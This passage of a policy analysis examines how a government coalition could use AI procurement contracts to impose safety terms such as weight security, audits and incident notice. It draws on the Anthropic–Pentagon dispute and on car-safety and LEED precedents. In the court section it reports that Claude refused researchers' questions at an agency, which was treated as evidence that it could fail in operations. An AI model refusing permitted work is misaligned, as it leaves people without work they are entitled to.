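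Keeping the weights secret matters again if a ministry trains a published model further on its own documents. The new weights differ from anything the public can download and may contain traces of those documents. The ministry, or the integrator that runs the model for it, is then responsible for guarding them, and Mistral is not.

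## When terms drive developers away and when they spread

A developer that finds a security standard too slow or expensive can refuse to sell to the coalition. It also has quieter ways to avoid changing its business, and most of them let the coalition announce a signed contract:

- It can withhold its best model, which means signing the terms but offering the coalition only older or weaker models.
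- It can sell only through a reseller that signs the terms and bears the risk of a breach, while the developer itself promises nothing.
- It can offer a separate government edition that meets the terms while its other products stay as they were.

If a developer openly refuses the terms, the coalition at least knows the developer's position. A developer that withholds its newest models from the coalition is harder to deal with because it may be complying with every term. The coalition's institutes could spend a month testing a model that criminals have had for a year, while banks receive its untested successor. A clause could require the developer to offer the coalition any model within, say, 60 days of selling it to businesses in a member country, or explain the delay. Some delays are innocent, since government security certificates take time.

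Resellers can turn a safety term into a kind of insurance by adding the expected penalty to their price. If a reseller sees a 10% chance each year that the developer's conduct will cost it a $2 million penalty, it can add $200,000 to the annual price and sign. The ministry will receive compensation if something goes wrong, but the developer has no new reason to prevent it.

A developer can meet a term that covers only the product by offering a separate edition, without leaving the market. This becomes an evasion if the coalition wanted to change how the developer tests or guards all its models. All three of these responses can leave the developer's general safety practice unchanged, so the number of signed contracts is a poor measure of what a coalition has achieved.

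### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a developer losing government business over a contract term. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. As Tillipman points out, Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That wording could cover refusals trained into a model as well as limits written into a contract.

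Anthropic already had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It said its contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for either. After the talks failed, Hegseth directed the Pentagon on February 27 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately.

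The formal determination came on March 3, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It relied on two statutes and affected both the Pentagon's own use and contractors' work for the Pentagon. The break was incomplete in practice. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and federal agencies were among the customers that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June.

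OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth announced the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was rushed. In the disclosed text, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store.

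Under the amendments that followed, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally" because an agency could argue that it had collected Americans' data only as a by-product of another task. She considers OpenAI's technical controls potentially more useful than the wording. OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software and can check for itself whether anyone crosses its limits.

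By July, OpenAI was describing its contracts more firmly. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes a company statement that the contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits are close to the ones over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted to enforce its limits itself, whereas OpenAI's agreement leaves much of the interpretation to the government.

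### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one based on a defense statute about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A permanent injunction against that designation remains in force.

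On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

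The judges accepted two pieces of evidence that Claude might fail in an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government edition, after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

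The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by late November, so the Pentagon could still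 exclude Anthropic.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that on November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Anthropic has described. The difference matters because a company that objects only to fully autonomous weapons could still help design a radar.

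### What the dispute says about exit

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence that safety terms would drive developers away. Anthropic was willing to lose a government customer over a term, but the Pentagon was demanding fewer restrictions, whereas a safety-minded coalition would demand more. Anthropic's refusal also won it support from users and competitors' employees. A developer that left to avoid reporting break-ins within 72 hours could hardly expect the same support.

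The Pentagon case does show that a developer may reject a term for reasons other than money. The direct loss was small, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $60 billion in revenue used in the earlier worked example. But Anthropic also risked losing business with defense contractors and getting into a long fight with its home government. A developer might object as strongly to foreign inspectors in its research cluster, even if it should sign according to the acceptance condition.

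The Pentagon's power over its suppliers put Anthropic's contractor business at risk. A coalition could use similar power more gently by requiring its contractors to use only AI that meets the pooled terms when they work on its contracts. A developer that refused the terms would then risk losing sales to those contractors as well as the governments' direct spending. The requirement should cover only work for the coalition, because a rule covering everything a contractor does would probably conflict with EU procurement law.

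OpenAI's quick deal shows how much competition helps a buyer that needs only one willing supplier. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. A coalition that only wants a safe product also needs just one supplier. But if it hopes to change how the whole industry guards its models, acceptance by Mistral alone would not change what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

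The coalition should also consider who interprets its terms. A developer may readily promise to report "serious" incidents if it gets to decide which incidents are serious. If a neutral expert could settle such questions within days, the exact wording would matter less, and both sides might accept the expert's decisions more easily than each other's.

The appeals court's reasoning may give American developers another reason to make separate editions. If the way a company trains its model can make it a supply chain risk, a developer might hesitate to build a foreign coalition's restrictions into the model it also sells to the Pentagon, and could put them in a separate edition instead. This is speculative, since none of the five terms directly limits military use.

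### Why developers sold to agencies for a dollar

In the summer before the dispute, developers had competed to give their products to the US government almost for free. GSA announced these offers in 2025 under OneGov, its program for negotiating on behalf of all agencies:

| Developer | Product | Price per agency | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | One year |
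| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 | 18 months |

An agency with 50,000 users would pay $12 million a year at an assumed $20 per user per month. At $1 for the whole agency, the developer gives up nearly all of that revenue and still has to pay for the computing, so it must expect something else in return.

The most likely benefit was future business. Once an agency's 50,000 employees have learned to use Claude and the agency has connected it to its files, switching suppliers is inconvenient, so the developer can charge more when the offer ends. Second, government use may reassure banks and hospitals. Third, developers may have wanted goodwill from an administration that decides policy on export controls and data centers. We can't tell from the prices alone which of these mattered most. Allied governments could offer the first two benefits, but Washington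 has far more to offer on the third.

A developer that accepts a token price to get into an agency probably won't leave over a term that is easy to meet, such as deleting files on time. But these deals also weaken the usual penalties. Withholding 5% of a $1 payment takes only five cents from the developer, so a contract at a token price needs penalties set as fixed sums. The deals didn't secure lasting goodwill either. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products about six months after its offer.

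### The cars that GSA bought

Buyers' terms sometimes spread to people who never signed the contract. Modern car safety rules in the United States began partly with the government's own cars. According to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), Congressman Kenneth Roberts of Alabama opened hearings on car safety in 1956, and the most important law to come out of them required safety devices on cars bought by the federal government. Congress passed that law, Public Law 88-515, in August 1964.

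GSA had to write the standards. Its *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* is dated June 30, 1965, and set an effective date of September 28, 1966, so manufacturers had about 15 months to prepare. By October 1966, the government required 26 features on the cars it bought. *Safety Legislation*, a New Zealand newspaper report from July 1966, predicted that the same 26 would form the basis of a law for all American cars. They included collapsible steering columns, brakes with two separate circuits and seat belt anchorages.

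Some safety features reached ordinary buyers before any law required them. According to Time, General Motors announced in 1966 that all its 1967 models would have a collapsible steering column and independent front and rear brakes. Government orders can't have been the company's main source of revenue, because Americans bought around nine million cars a year and a single federal order might cover a few thousand. But using one steering column for government cars and another for the rest requires two sets of parts, tests and instructions, so it is often simpler to fit the safer one to every car.

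Manufacturers faced other pressures besides GSA's standards. Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the industry's designs, and the Senate was holding hearings on a general law. General Motors may have acted to improve its reputation or to prepare for rules it expected. The timing alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

The link to the later law is clearer. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and it required standards for all new vehicles by January 31, 1968. Bunch and Kubacki name GSA as one of the two main sources for the new safety agency's first standards. The list also came up in the British parliament, where a minister said, according to Hansard (1966), that British rules already covered five of the most significant features and that most of the others were common on British-built cars. He was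 in touch with Washington to avoid conflicting standards.

Safety rules for government cars may also have driven manufacturers away. In early 1968, GSA sought 3,177 sedans and received a bid only from American Motors, when it would normally get three or four bids. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, blamed safety rules that raised costs while Congress kept a price limit of $1,500 per sedan. Similar cars sold to dealers for more than $1,900. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suspected that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were quietly boycotting the government.

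Walberg opposed the rules and his article is an editorial, but the prices support part of his argument. By then federal safety standards applied to all new cars, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid them by refusing to sell to GSA. The price limit explains the missing bids more simply. A coalition that demands expensive security but keeps its budget at last year's level could lose bids for the same reason.

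### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) offers better evidence because it compares places that adopted a buying rule with similar places that didn't. Some Californian cities had required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for things like energy use and materials. Simcoe and Toffel examined whether private developers adopted LEED too, even though the rules in the study didn't apply to them.

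They collected data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore matched cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of residents' environmental preferences. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 comparison cities. They used the same matching for cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one.

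| Effect of each year since a city adopted the rule | In the city itself | In neighboring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 more, about 30% of the average total for the whole period | 0.15 more, about 12% of the average total |
| Professionals with LEED accreditation | 9.2 more, about 22% of the average total | 0.7 more, about 10% of the average total |

The neighboring cities had no rule of their own, so favors from their planning offices are unlikely to explain the spread of LEED there. The paper's explanation is that the rules led local suppliers to get trained. Architects don't want to study for an exam until clients ask for green buildings, and clients don't want to order green buildings until they can find qualified architects. A city's own orders give architects a reason to qualify, which makes it easier for other clients to find them. Consistent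 with this explanation, the effect was no stronger in greener cities, where it would probably have been larger if the rules had mainly raised awareness.

The result isn't certain. Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the 26 cities and the cities they were compared with. In a comparison of changes before and after each rule, the effect in the cities that adopted one was still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the effect in neighboring cities was significant. The study also counted registrations rather than energy saved.

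Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result where government buys little, the standard brings few private benefits, or the technology is already mature. Government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, while the coalition's assumed share of a developer's revenue is 2%. Green buildings also commanded rents about 3% to 5% higher, so owners had a financial reason to follow the city's example. But few customers currently pay a developer extra for guarding its model weights well.

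### When a developer would apply a term to everyone

The two precedents suggest that a term is most likely to spread if it is cheap to apply everywhere, costly to provide in two versions, and visible to other customers. A developer that considers only its profits will apply a term to everyone if:

*extra cost of covering everyone < cost of running two versions + what other customers would pay for it*

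Suppose a developer needs better software to detect break-ins by its own agents. Running it only on systems connected with the coalition would cost an extra $8 million a year, because staff would have to keep those systems separate. Running it across the whole company would instead cost an extra $5 million a year, so the developer would do that even if no other customer valued the improvement. If company-wide coverage cost an extra $40 million, the developer would choose it only if other customers valued the improvement at more than the $32 million difference.

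The second condition is harder to meet for software than it was for cars, because a developer can give two customers different data settings at almost no cost. Training two frontier models is expensive, however, so a safeguard trained into the shared weights is more likely to reach other customers than a contract clause or an account setting. The table applies the three conditions to the five terms.

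| Term | Cheap to apply everywhere? | Costly to run two versions? | Visible to other customers? | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-use limits | Not for consumers, whose chats some developers want for training | No | Yes, in published terms | Little beyond businesses, which often have a training ban already |
| Incident notification | Detection is fairly cheap; notices bring bad publicity and legal risk | Yes for detection, no for notices | Yes, if the clause is public | Better detection spreads; notices spread if customers ask |
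| Pre-deployment access | Yes, if it doesn't delay the release | Yes for changes to the weights, no for screening software | Only if institutes publish results | Fixes to the shared model reach everyone |
| Audit rights | Mostly, since one audit can inform many customers | Yes for company-wide controls | Only if customers can see a summary | Good if the developer can share the report |
| Weight security | No, but the protection covers every customer | Yes, because guarding one copy does little | Barely, without a certificate | Automatic for every copy the term covers |

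The terms that developers would accept most readily tend to spread least. Developers can easily agree to a data limit because they can apply it to a single customer. Weight security is harder to agree to because it can't be confined to one customer, but once a developer complies, every hospital and bank that uses the same model also benefits. A coalition that measured success only by the number of terms accepted would overrate the data limit.

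Some changes to the wording can make terms more likely to spread. If institutes find that a model helps to design a weapon, the contract could require the developer to fix the shared model instead of adding a filter to the government's version. If the coalition publishes its notification clause, a bank's lawyers can request the same one. Letting the developer show other customers a summary of each audit could help it recover some of the cost, much as building owners display a LEED plaque in the lobby.

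Audit rights may also spread through the supply of auditors, as LEED did through architects. If the coalition's orders lead more firms to train auditors, a bank that later wants its own audit will find someone to do it. This is the closest parallel between the building study and AI, though nobody has tested it.

A standard that spreads can also discourage developers from exceeding it. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable products may lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. If every coalition contract requires SL3, a developer that had planned to work toward SL4 might stop at SL3. Paying a bonus for higher levels would reduce this risk where the coalition can verify those levels.

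### The case against using contracts

Critics can accept all this and still think procurement is the wrong way to make safety rules. Tillipman's complaint about the lack of public deliberation also applies to a coalition, because its purchasing officials would decide how much risk the public should bear from models the government may not use.

The remedies also come too late for both sides. Under ordinary US government contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. A ministry could cancel its licenses after a theft, but by then the thief would have the model.

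A more political objection is that governments can use the same purchasing power for opposite ends. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) notes that the ruling may turn a tool against hostile suppliers into one against domestic companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. Allied governments that use purchases to shape a developer's safety practices will find it harder to object when Washington uses its own purchases to remove them. That is a real drawback, although Washington did not need their example to use its purchases this way.

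Contract terms might also make a law less likely. Ministers could cite the pooled contract as proof that they had acted, and developers could argue that further rules were unnecessary. A coalition could also entrench a bad standard. Simcoe and Toffel raise this danger for standards written by firms hoping to avoid stricter regulation, which is a reason not to let developers write the weight-security list alone.

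A contract can prepare for a law without replacing it. GSA's car standards gave regulators a draft to work from, and federal orders let manufacturers try the requirements on a small part of their production. A coalition could do the same by publishing its terms, what they cost and which ones inspectors managed to check. Legislators could then test a developer's claim that a term is impossible to meet, such as reporting a break-in within 72 hours, by looking at how often developers have already met it.

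The car case supports only part of this reply. The 1966 rules took much of their content from GSA, but much of the political pressure for them came from public anger over road deaths, which a purchasing contract can't create. AI law has also developed in a different order, with some laws passed before any coalition contract. California already requires reports of some incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so contracts on those subjects would mostly extend existing laws. Contracts have more room to set precedents for later laws on weight security and government testing before release.

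Buyers can still help raise standards after a law sets a minimum. In 1970, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that GSA "again" set standards for government cars above the legal minimum. The NTSB wanted the Transportation Department to learn from GSA's experience when raising the minimum for everyone.
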